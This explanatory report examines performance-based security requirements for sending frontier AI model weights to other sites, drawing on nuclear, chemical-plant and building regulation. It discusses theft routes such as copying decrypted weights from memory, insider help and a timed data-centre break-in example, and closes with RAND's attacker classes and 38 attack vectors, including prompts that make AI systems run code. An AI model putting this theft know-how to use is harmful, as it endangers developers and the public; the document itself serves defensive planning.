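# Performance-based security requirements for transferring frontier AI model weights

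## What are model weights, and why are they moved?

Model weights are the numbers that a computer adjusts while training an AI model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that there are billions of them and that they represent what the model knows. The weights and the code that runs them make up a working model. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers keep the weights of their most capable models secret, and these are known as closed weights.

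A developer that keeps its weights closed may still send a usable copy to another facility, organisation or country, over a network or on a drive. The safety of that copy then depends on its destination. Whoever sets the terms of the transfer can list the equipment the recipient must install. A performance-based security requirement instead specifies how well the recipient must protect the weights and against which attackers, and the recipient chooses how to do so.

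### The file and its size

Before training, the weights hold random values. The training program feeds the model text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these steps, the developer stops training and saves the values. The saved file contains long tables of numbers, each labeled with its place in the model.

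Its size follows from a multiplication:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the learned numbers. A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each is stored in one byte, two terabytes at two bytes each, and 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. Rounding the numbers coarsely enough to fit in half a byte usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but a thief might well accept that loss for a smaller file.

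RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to secure weights, wrote that frontier models (the most capable of their time) were reaching terabytes in size and would grow. It said this size helps defenders, because a very large outflow of data is easier to notice or block. But size does little to stop a person who can walk out with the weights on a drive, since shops sell pocket-sized drives that hold several terabytes.

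A copy of the weights still works outside the developer's control, because the file needs no licence check or connection to the developer's servers. RAND names only two other things that someone with the weights needs. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one, and a thousand tokens make about 750 words). The other is the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. That plan is short enough for an engineer to memorise, many employees have to know it, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

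Training a frontier model from scratch is expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific survey advised by more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are the product of that spending, and anyone with access to them can copy them in hours.

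### Where the copies go

Most reasons for moving weights are ordinary. A developer that serves users around the clock needs more machines than one site can hold, so it opens data centres abroad or rents space in them. A defence or intelligence agency may want to use a model on a network with no internet connection, which requires putting a copy on that network. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes want to examine a model's internals as well as its answers.

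Companies may also want a model on their own hardware because they cannot let their data leave their own systems. Bengio and colleagues list this privacy as an advantage of published weights, since users can run the model themselves without sending anything to a third party's servers. A bank that wants the same privacy with a closed model has to persuade the developer to give it a copy of the weights.

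What changes from one destination to another is who has control after delivery. Contracts differ, but the usual starting positions follow from who owns the site:

| Destination | Who runs the machines | Who holds the decryption keys | Whose staff can reach the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre abroad | The developer | The developer | The developer's employees, many of them hired locally |
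| Rented data centre abroad | The landlord, usually a cloud company | The developer, though the keys have to work on the landlord's machines | The landlord's technicians on site, the developer's engineers from a distance |
| Government's isolated network | The agency or its contractor | The agency | Officials and contractors with security clearance |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator or its cloud provider | The evaluator, unless the developer unlocks each session | The evaluator's researchers |
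| Customer's own hardware | The customer | The customer, unless the hardware can keep the keys from its owner | The customer's administrators |

The column on keys can make the weights seem safer than they are. Keeping the keys to a file in a rented data centre protects the file while it is not in use. But to run the model, a machine that belongs to the data centre's owner must receive the key and decrypt the weights.

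A developer keeps the most control when it moves weights to its own data centre abroad, because it chooses the equipment and hires the guards. The local government can still search the premises and give orders to staff. If the weights go to an isolated government network, the developer may be unable to monitor its model at all, because no usage records come back and its engineers may not be allowed on site.

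### Remote access leaves the weights in place

Most people who use a closed model send text to the developer's servers and get text back, without ever receiving the weights. This lets the developer watch for misuse and cut it off. For example, CBS News reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people using its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned the accounts and reported them. If those users had held the weights, Anthropic probably would not have known about the use, and it would have had no accounts to ban.

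Remote access is the natural alternative to transferring the weights. According to RAND, most uses of a model do not require unrestricted read access to the full weights, so a developer can place them behind interfaces that resist copying.

This claim is harder to defend for evaluation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access lets the evaluator see all of the model's internal calculations and retrain it. Evaluators often get only black-box access, and the paper argues that this makes it easier to miss a dangerous capability.

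Evaluators can get deeper access without a copy of the weights by using some grey-box and white-box tools through a suitable interface while the weights remain with the developer. Charnock and colleagues think the privacy-preserving versions of these tools must become more efficient at large scale and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them widely. Until then, some evaluators will have a reasonable case for requesting a copy.

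Remote access also leaks information about a model, but in smaller amounts. If the interface returns the probabilities behind each word, an outsider can work out details such as the model's size. Competitors can also train their own systems on a model's answers. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of doing so. The result is an imitation of the model. The developer can slow this imitation by closing accounts or limiting what the interface returns, but neither measure affects a copy of the weights on someone else's drive.

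### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can restore it. How much this helps depends on what is happening to the data.

Weights are at rest when they are stored on a drive. The operator encrypts the file and keeps the key somewhere else, ideally in a tamper-resistant device, so that someone who steals only the drive cannot read the weights.

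Weights in transit travel over a network or on a physical drive carried by a courier. On a network, the sending and receiving machines first agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt the weights, so an eavesdropper can't read them. For a physical drive, the sender encrypts the contents and delivers the key by a separate route. Banks and governments have protected stored and travelling data in these ways for decades. When such protection fails, the cause is often careless handling of keys.

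Unlike weights in storage or transit, weights in use have to be unencrypted, because the processor does arithmetic with the actual values. The accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) read the weights, or in some designs a portion of them, from memory for each token they produce. On a busy server, the unencrypted weights may therefore stay in memory for weeks. An administrator with full rights over the machine, or an intruder who has stolen those rights, may be able to copy them, and encrypting the drive and the cable does not prevent this. The weights of a one-terabyte model also do not fit in the memory of a single current accelerator, so the operator has to spread them over several chips and protect the links between them as well.

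Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, but they require far too much computation to run a frontier model. The practical approach is a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The keys stay inside the chip, and even the machine's operating system cannot read the data in the protected area.

In an ordinary data centre, the likely attacker is a stranger on the network. But a developer that sends weights to a customer or a rented data centre abroad may have to protect them from the building's owner, who can open the server, attach instruments to it and take as long as they like. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, holds that trusted execution environments are not enough for some highly sensitive national-security settings. It proposes research into further hardware to guard the weights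 there, which a sender cannot order today.

### What a theft would cost, and the record so far

A developer whose weights are stolen keeps its own copy, but it loses exclusive use of something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and control over what the model does. It cannot recall the weights once copies multiply. Bengio and colleagues point out that a thief could strip the safeguards from stolen models, which would on average be more capable than models with published weights. The thief would also face none of the legal and commercial pressures that push companies towards caution.

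Governments worry about losing a national lead in AI. Alper reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wrote to the heads of five American AI companies, warning that China could eliminate the US advantage with a single theft. Khanna asked the companies for data on every known attempt to access their weights and asked them to describe their defences.

The damage from a theft may be limited. The same safety report estimates that the best published models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a stolen model would soon lose its advantage unless the thief could improve it. How much this limits the damage depends on what the newest models can do that published ones cannot, since an attacker may need only a few months of unrestricted use.

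Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The two findings are consistent if a leak by someone who was allowed to have the file does not count as theft. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks happened after the developer had deliberately handed over a copy, as happens in a transfer.

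Model weights may have been stolen more often than the known cases suggest. Copying a file leaves the original untouched, so a victim may never notice the theft, and a victim that does notice has reasons not to disclose it. Alper writes that few cases of stolen weights are known, but the story gives no example.

In the closest later case, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that intruders had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. It first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models (TechRadar, *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*). On 9 November it corrected this, saying the breach had touched "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers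 of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). A Chinese summary of the company's notice, 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights.

None of these accounts mentions a frontier developer's closed weights, and the intruders seem to have wanted access to models that they could resell. The case therefore does not overturn the December 2025 finding. But criminals did reach model files at a company that stores them for others, and the company took about a month to disclose it.

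### Someone else's protection

The second Fireworks break-in is more instructive for anyone planning to transfer model weights. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted some of the company's development machines. On 24 October they used that provider to reach the machines and run their own program. Customers had trusted Fireworks with their data, and Fireworks relied in turn on the provider. Notion, a software company and Fireworks customer, heard of the incident on 2 November and had Fireworks' copy of its data deleted.

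A developer that has sent its weights abroad would be in a worse position than Notion. Deleting the recipient's copy does not help if an intruder already has another. The recipient answers to its own government, whose courts may force it to grant access or forbid it to report a breach. It probably bought its servers and laid out its network before the developer contacted it, and it may have good reasons to keep them. The developer cannot recall the weights once it has sent them, so it has to decide whether the recipient's security is good enough, even though it did not design that security or choose the equipment and cannot change the law that applies there.

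## What is a performance-based security requirement, and where has one been tried?

Regulators of food plants, chemical works and nuclear reactors also have to set security or safety requirements for sites they do not run. They can tell the operator what to install, what result to achieve, or how to plan.

### Three forms of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work that they target: planning, acting or output. A prescriptive requirement, which they call technology-based, targets the acting stage by naming equipment to use or steps to follow. A performance requirement targets the output. It might cap workers' exposure to a chemical and let the employer choose between better ventilation and a different process. A management-based requirement targets planning by requiring the firm to study its hazards and write a plan to control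 them.

Management-based rules are less familiar, but they are common in food safety. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify each point where they could control contamination, set their own limit for it, and monitor whether they stayed within it. Such rules don't always require a firm to follow its own plan. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but doesn't require them to carry it out.

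A rule about model weights could take any of these forms:

| Form | What the operator must do | What an inspector looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Encrypt the stored weights with a named algorithm, keep the keys in an approved tamper-resistant device, and admit staff to the server room only in pairs | The algorithm, the device and the entry log |
| Performance | Stop a described attacker from taking a usable copy of the weights out of the facility | Evidence that this attacker would fail |
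| Management-based | Analyse how someone could steal the weights, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan, and revise it every year and after every incident | The analysis, the plan and records showing that staff follow it |

Suppose an administrator copies the weights from memory while the model is running. The operator may have met every requirement in the prescriptive version, but it has violated the performance-based version, though nobody might find out. Under the management-based version, compliance largely depends on whether the operator considered this risk when it wrote its plan.

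Few real rules are purely performance-based or purely design-based. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop at which US regulators and researchers described a spectrum between the two. The Mercatus Center, a US research centre, repeats a saying from the Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." An operator under that rule could choose any method but could not know when it had done enough.

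A regulator can narrow the required result until both sides can measure it. In one of the workshop's examples, a loose standard requires a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight one requires it to keep them three feet from the track. For weights, a loose standard might be "prevent unauthorised copying", and a tight one might be "a guard must receive every door alarm within 30 seconds". But a tighter standard gives the operator less freedom. Coglianese and colleagues point out that a standard for a single pump's performance may leave a factory very little choice.

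### Why theft is harder to measure than smoke

A regulator can put a sensor in a factory chimney and compare the reading with the legal limit. For model weights, the equivalent measurement would be the number of stolen copies. The facility's operator may not know that number, and the regulator would learn little even from a true count of zero, because a facility that nobody has attacked has the same count as one that has repelled ten attacks.

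Performance standards are easiest to apply where inspectors can measure the result directly. The workshop participants noted that for rare disasters, regulators have to predict performance instead, usually with a model that depends on assumptions such as how people will react to a fire alarm. One participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", where a firm interprets its own model in whatever way makes its proposal look good.

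Unlike fire, theft also involves an opponent, who looks for the weakest route and changes plans when the operator strengthens it. A facility that passed a test against last year's methods may fail against this year's. An estimate based on past attacks can likewise become useless as soon as someone finds a new way in.

Regulators therefore use substitutes they can test, usually the chance that the operator detects an intruder, the time an intruder needs to get through the barriers, and the money, skill and equipment a successful attack requires. Testers can measure detection and delay by trying to break in. The resources an attack requires are harder to measure, because estimates depend on the judgement of people who know how to carry out such attacks. A substitute helps only while it tracks the real risk. For example, even an excellent sensor on the front door does little to stop theft by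 someone who works in the building.

A firm can also meet the test and defeat its purpose. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of Volkswagen, which evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with software that detected official tests and cut emissions only while they lasted. Coglianese also describes manufacturers that complied honestly with a US requirement for medicine bottles that children could not open. Adults could not easily open the bottles either, and some left the caps off, which put children at greater risk. Similarly, a recipient of model weights whose only duty was to prevent copying might lock down its servers so tightly that its own engineers could no longer install security updates.

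Applied to model weights, Coglianese and Lazer's theory favors management-based rules over performance requirements. In their account, performance requirements are workable when a government can easily measure the output, and prescriptive ones are workable when the regulated firms are similar and their technology is stable. They see the strongest case for management-based rules when neither condition holds. Facilities that hold weights differ a great deal and replace their chips every few years, and theft is hard to measure.

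But Coglianese and Lazer also accept a measurement that correlates well with the output. The case for a performance requirement therefore depends on whether detection, delay and cost to the attacker reliably predict theft. Nuclear regulators have worked on this question for about half a century.

### The attacker a reactor must withstand

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, bases their security on a design basis threat, a description of the attacker that each plant must be able to defeat. The description gives the attacker's general characteristics, and plants use it to work out defences for their own sites (NRC, 2007). RAND has since drawn up classes of attacker that might target model weights, and these can serve the same purpose.

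The public version of the threat, in the regulation 10 CFR 73.1, includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, insider help, automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission keeps the number of attackers and other details secret. It revised the threat in April 2003, after the September 2001 attacks, and ordered plants to rewrite their security plans. NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) records that the commission finished reviewing the new plans in October 2004 and kept their details secret.

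Under another regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, a plant's owner does not have to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because defence against states is the government's job. A developer sending weights abroad can't leave foreign governments out of its planning, since a foreign intelligence service may be the thief it worries about most.

The main security rule for reactors, 10 CFR 73.55 (eCFR, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*), starts by stating the result that security must achieve. The operator must be able to detect, assess, intercept and neutralise attackers up to the design basis threat at all times. The operator must also prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The commission can require the operator to demonstrate this ability.

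The rule is only partly a performance requirement, because it also prescribes specific measures. It requires at least ten armed responders, a bullet-resistant control room and two physical barriers around vital equipment. It sets a minimum light level of 0.2 foot-candles, roughly that of a dim street, for certain outdoor areas. The operator must also write four security plans and have the commission approve them, which is a management-based requirement.

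The ten responders are a minimum, and the operator must calculate how many its own defence needs and commit to that number in its plan. The minimum protects the public if an operator's analysis is too optimistic, but it may require guards that a well-designed plant does not need. The lighting rule is more flexible, because an operator can use low-light technology instead. Coglianese and colleagues call such a provision an equivalency clause, which lets a firm depart from a named measure if it shows that something else performs as well.

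Reactor rules are mainly about sabotage. The NRC's rules on theft are a closer parallel to model weights, because they protect material that a thief could carry away and use. Firms that hold enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium must protect it against a separate design basis threat for theft. Under the regulations in the eCFR, companies that import or export such quantities must also provide a protection system or arrange for one. The rules cover material in transit too, according to a draft NRC guide, so a sender can't leave security to the recipient once the shipment is on its way.

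In 2026 the commission moved closer to a pure performance requirement. On 25 March it announced Part 53, a new licensing route for reactors, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes the route as optional and less prescriptive than the older ones. A plant that takes it can follow either 73.55 or a new security rule, 10 CFR 73.100.

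CustomsMobile's *Technology-inclusive requirements for physical protection of licensed activities at commercial nuclear plants* reproduces the new rule, which sets no minimum number of guards. An operator may rely on the local police if its barriers delay attackers until the police arrive. An operator is exempt from the rest of the rule if it can show that, even with no guards or alarms, no attack within the design basis threat could cause a release of radiation above a set dose. The equivalent for weights would be a facility that never holds a usable copy, such as one that stores encrypted files but has no key to them.

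The wording of the goal also changed, from the "high assurance" of security that an operator must provide under 73.55 to "reasonable assurance" under 73.100. The commission had told its staff in 2016 to treat the two phrases as equivalent. Neither phrase is defined numerically, so an outsider can't tell from the text alone whether the new rule is as strict as the old one.

In June 2026, the commission proposed making its wider security rules more performance-based too. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) gives greater efficiency and less regulatory burden as reasons, along with continued assurance of security. The change is still only a proposal, and the new reactor rule is too recent to have a track record.

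### Delay counts only after detection

A locked door doesn't stop a determined intruder. It buys time, and that time is useful only if someone already knows about the intruder. A wall that takes an hour to cut through protects nothing if the first alarm is on the far side of it. Nuclear security engineers express this as an inequality:

time the intruder still needs when the alarm sounds > time to check the alarm + time for responders to arrive

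In a hypothetical data centre, a thief wants to steal the drives that hold the weights. It takes ten minutes to check an alarm and get guards to the server hall.

| Step | Time the step takes | Time the thief still needs when it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the fence | 1 minute | 14 minutes |
| Cross the yard | 1 minute | 13 minutes |
| Break the outer door | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Break the server hall door | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
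| Pull out the drives and leave | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

The guards arrive in time if the alarm goes off at the outer door, which leaves them 12 minutes, but not if it goes off at the server hall door, which leaves eight. Even a perfect sensor on the server hall door would therefore not improve the chance of stopping this thief, though it would alert the operator to the theft.

Suppose the fence sensor catches half of all intruders and the sensor on the outer door catches 90%. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the guards intercept the thief 95% of the time. Engineers multiply this 95% by the chance that the guards win the confrontation. If that chance is 80%, the defence works in 76% of attempts. The real figure is much lower if an insider can switch off both sensors at once, because the failures are then not independent.

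This operator could satisfy the inequality by hiring guards who arrive in six minutes, fitting a stronger server hall door, or moving the first reliable alarm outwards. A regulator who cares only about the result can accept any of these. The same logic applies to copying over a network, where the delay is the time the file takes to leave and the response is cutting the connection. However, nobody can intercept a file once it has left, whereas guards can still stop a thief carrying a drive at the gate.

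### Mock attacks and their results

Calculations like these depend on estimates of how fast guards move and whether alarms work. The NRC tests these estimates with force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team attacks a plant with weapons that fire laser beams instead of bullets. The attackers try to reach a target set, a group of equipment whose combined loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. If they simulate the destruction of a whole set, the plant's defence has failed. Since 2005, US law has required these exercises at each plant at least once every three years.

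In an earlier programme in the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses that paper reviews had missed at close to half of the plants they tested. All of these plants had approved security plans. The NRC's annual reports to Congress on the later programme show failures in a small minority of exercises. The public versions leave out most of the detail to avoid helping real attackers.

Security at the plants probably did improve, because they hired more guards and rebuilt their defences after 2001. But the exercises somewhat overstate how secure the plants are, because plants know the date in advance and the mock attackers stay within the design basis threat. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2003 that some plants used more guards in exercises than on an ordinary day. In 2004 the nuclear industry hired Wackenhut to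 supply the mock attackers, although the company also guarded about half of the country's plants and so had an obvious interest in its own guards doing well.

These problems are a good argument for surprise tests by independent attackers. Mock attacks in general are still useful, because they found weaknesses that plans and checklists had missed.

The 2011 security recommendations of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, let each country choose a prescriptive approach, a performance-based approach or a combination (INFCIRC/225/Revision 5). Under a performance-based approach, the country sets objectives for protecting against a defined threat, and the operator designs a system that meets them to a specified level of effectiveness.

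The agency's later guidance describes drawbacks to both approaches. Prescriptive rules are simple to inspect and don't require the state to share secret information about threats with every operator, but they can fit a particular site badly. The performance-based approach requires considerable expertise from both the operator and the regulator. A state can combine the two by setting performance requirements for its most dangerous material and fixed measures for the rest. A developer could similarly use fixed measures for older models and performance requirements for its most capable one.

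### Chemical plants and the cost of reviewing plans

The United States went further with chemical plants. Congress authorised a security programme in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (6 CFR Part 27) in 2007. They applied to high-risk sites that held dangerous chemicals, such as chlorine or the ingredients of explosives. The department placed each site in one of four risk tiers and held it to 18 performance standards, with the strictest expectations for the top tier.

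One of these standards repeated the delay principle by requiring the site to create enough time between detecting an attack and the attack succeeding. Others covered theft, computer systems and background checks on staff. Congress barred the department from rejecting a plan because it contained or lacked a particular measure. An official who thought a site needed a fence had to show that the plan would fail the standards without one.

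Each site reported its chemicals, assessed its vulnerabilities and submitted a security plan. Inspectors visited before the department gave final approval, and returned later to check that the site was following its plan. The process took far longer than intended, and by the end of 2011 the department had not approved any plans. In 2013 the GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to get through the roughly 3,000 plans still waiting, but the department later sped up and cleared the backlog sooner.

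The delay was partly due to the freedom the rule gave sites to choose their own measures. Every plan was different, so each one needed a reviewer who could judge whether an unfamiliar mix of measures was good enough. Poor management at the department also added to the delay.

Approval did not guarantee protection either. In 2015 the GAO reported that nearly half of the sites the department had gone back to inspect were not fully complying with their approved plans. This supports repeated inspection under any form of rule. A developer that approves a recipient's security before sending its weights would know little about that security a year later.

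Congress tried to help smaller sites in 2014 by creating a faster route for the two lower tiers. A site could skip much of the review by adopting measures the department specified. By 2017 only two of nearly 2,500 eligible sites had used it. Many had already written their own plans, so the ready-made measures saved them no effort, and some found the measures too rigid.

On 28 July 2023 Congress let the programme's legal authority expire. The department could no longer inspect the roughly 3,200 sites or make them follow their plans, though many presumably kept their fences and cameras. A developer that relies on a recipient's national law to protect its weights runs the same risk, so it would be wise to write the requirement into its contract with the recipient as well.

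### New Zealand's leaking houses

Critics of performance-based rules often cite New Zealand, which replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code in the early 1990s. The code required walls and roofs to resist outside moisture adequately but let builders choose how. Many built houses with smooth, plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the frame, little or no roof overhang, and untreated timber inside the walls. Water got trapped behind the cladding and rotted the timber.

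In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes had the problem, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. By then some of the companies that had built the houses no longer existed. Owners sued local councils instead, because council inspectors had approved the work.

Like the theft of model weights, the failure can go unnoticed at first. A new house is dry on the day of the inspection, and the rot appears years later. The word "adequately" gave inspectors no test to apply, so they had to judge from the drawings whether an unfamiliar wall would stay dry, and they often accepted designs on little evidence.

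The usual remedy is a list of measures deemed to comply. An operator that follows the list has met the requirement and needs no further proof. Other operators may use a different method if they show that it performs as well. The list gives small firms certainty without preventing others from trying new methods.

But New Zealand already had such a list, the "Acceptable Solutions" that came with its code and that councils had to accept. From 1998 these allowed untreated timber in wall frames, so some of the rotting houses contained timber that the list had permitted. After a government inquiry in 2002, the country again required treated timber, required a drained gap behind riskier types of cladding, and began to license builders. The list helped only after it was corrected, and its mistake had affected far more houses than one builder's mistake would have.

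### Choosing a form for model weights

The best argument for performance requirements is that operators know their own sites and can find cheaper or better protection than a regulator can. A recipient that already has a guarded building can spend its money on securing its servers. It can also adopt a better chip without waiting for the regulator to amend a rule. AI hardware changes so fast that a list of approved equipment would soon be out of date.

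However, the operator bears the cost of proving that it meets the standard. Coglianese and colleagues report that some small firms would rather be told what to do than pay to work out what would comply. Trade associations and governments often publish voluntary codes of practice to help them. In practice, these codes can become the detailed rules that the performance standard was supposed to replace, because few firms want to explain to an inspector why they did something else.

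The regulator needs expertise too. An inspector who has spent years checking hardware against a list may struggle to judge whether a whole facility works, and some workshop participants thought the change could take a generation. One said a government might have to monitor each firm so closely that it was "essentially running everything again." A developer that checks its own recipients has the advantage of knowing how its model runs and where the weights are exposed, but it has less experience judging guards and locks in a foreign country.

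Prescriptive rules also have a weakness, as workshop participants observed, because nobody may know how much protection a list of equipment provides, and the list can make that easy to overlook. Under a performance requirement, someone at least has to ask whether the described attacker would succeed.

Coglianese and colleagues searched the research literature and asked experts around the world, but found no systematic study comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) warns regulators against trusting the intuitive appeal of performance standards, though it does not reject them. The cases here don't allow a fair comparison either, because reactors have had far more money and inspection than chemical plants or houses.

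A mixture of design standards and performance-based requirements is the sensible choice for weights. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) also suggests a hybrid for government-enforced rules on AI developers. According to the workshop, design standards may be preferable where the danger is high and existing technology works well. Encryption of stored weights meets both conditions, so a rule can require it directly. The technology for protecting weights in use from a building's owner is still changing, and any list of required equipment would soon be out of date. For that protection, the rule should state the result, require the operator to plan for it and keep testing whether it holds.

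A deemed-to-comply list could still help a small recipient, such as an outside evaluator with a few servers. Each entry would name a complete configuration, down to the software version, and the attacker it can withstand. The list should also have an expiry date, and someone should be responsible for withdrawing an entry when researchers break it, because a thief who found the weakness could use it against every recipient that had followed that entry.

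## How is the attacker written into the requirement?

A facility is secure only against particular attackers. A locked server room with encrypted drives will stop most burglars, but not an administrator who has the keys. If a transfer agreement requires the operator to keep the weights "secure" without specifying the attackers, the operator can defend only against burglars and claim to have complied.

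Companies that test safes avoid this problem by stating which tools a safe must resist and for how long. UL, an American testing company, rates a safe TL-30 if its door holds for 30 minutes of working time against a set list of hand and power tools. A buyer who expects thieves with a cutting torch knows to look for a different rating. A threat specification does the same for model weights by describing in writing the attackers a facility must withstand.

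### What the description has to settle

| Item | What the author has to decide |
|---|---|
| Skill | Can the attackers find new software flaws, or only use published ones? |
| Budget | How much can they spend on this operation, and do tools they already own count? |
| Staff | How many people take part, and what can each of them do? |
| Time | Do they have days, months or years? |
| Starting access | Do they begin outside the network or with a stolen login? |
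| Insiders | How many employees help them, and can one be an administrator? |
| Physical reach | Can they enter the building, open a server or rob a courier? |
| Supply-chain reach | Can they tamper with software updates or equipment before delivery? |
| Aim | Do they need a complete copy, and do they need to stay unnoticed? |
| Tolerated chance of success | How likely may a theft be, and over what period? |

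The budget is easy to get wrong. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. An intelligence agency that already has such a flaw can reuse it for almost nothing, so a defence that looks too expensive to defeat may be cheap for that agency to defeat. The specification should therefore list what attackers already have separately from what they can spend.

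The attacker's aim affects which defences work. A spy who wants the theft to stay secret may copy the weights over several months to avoid setting off an alarm. A criminal who plans to sell them may take everything in one night and not care if the theft is discovered the next morning.

The attacker's tolerated chance of success needs a time period as well as a percentage. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator could truthfully describe this facility as 95% effective against a single attempt, even though a determined attacker would probably get in within a few years.

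### RAND's five classes of attacker

If each developer described the attacker in its own way, agreements would be hard to compare. RAND's 2024 study offers a common scale of five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each describes an operation rather than a named group, because the same agency may assign a few people to one target and a thousand to another. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research secrets, reproduces the definitions with the same figures.

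| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access with much less money and skill | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
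| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, espionage and physical operations | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

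The figures are rough upper limits, and each class includes the abilities of those below it. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5.

Each class has a matching security level. An SL3 system can likely thwart an OC3 operation, for example, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most OC4 operations. For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. RAND also gives what it calls a benchmark of example measures for each level, including two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

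In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models. These facilities would have limited connectivity and fixed software, which many commercial operators would find hard to accept.

### The 38 routes to the weights

To work out which measures belong at each level, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. Most have succeeded against real organisations, though not necessarily against AI companies.

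| Category | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using old flaws that the victim has not fixed, known flaws without a full fix, newly found flaws, or a large stock of secret ones |
| Taking over existing logins | 4 | Tricking staff, cracking passwords, using leaked ones, expanding an account's rights |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Weak encryption, deliberate backdoors, faulty code, stolen secrets that the system relies on |
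| Bypassing security altogether | 3 | Wrong settings, less secure copies of the data, weaker ways to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws or tampering in machine-learning software, prompts that make a system run code, and two ways of copying a model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching isolated networks, reading signals that equipment gives off, wiretaps |
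| Physical access | 7 | Reaching machines on or off site, planting devices, evading entry controls, breaking into protected hardware, armed break-in, military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment or services, compromised code, vendors that hold information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion, planted job applicants, pressure on the organisation, access that the organisation approves |

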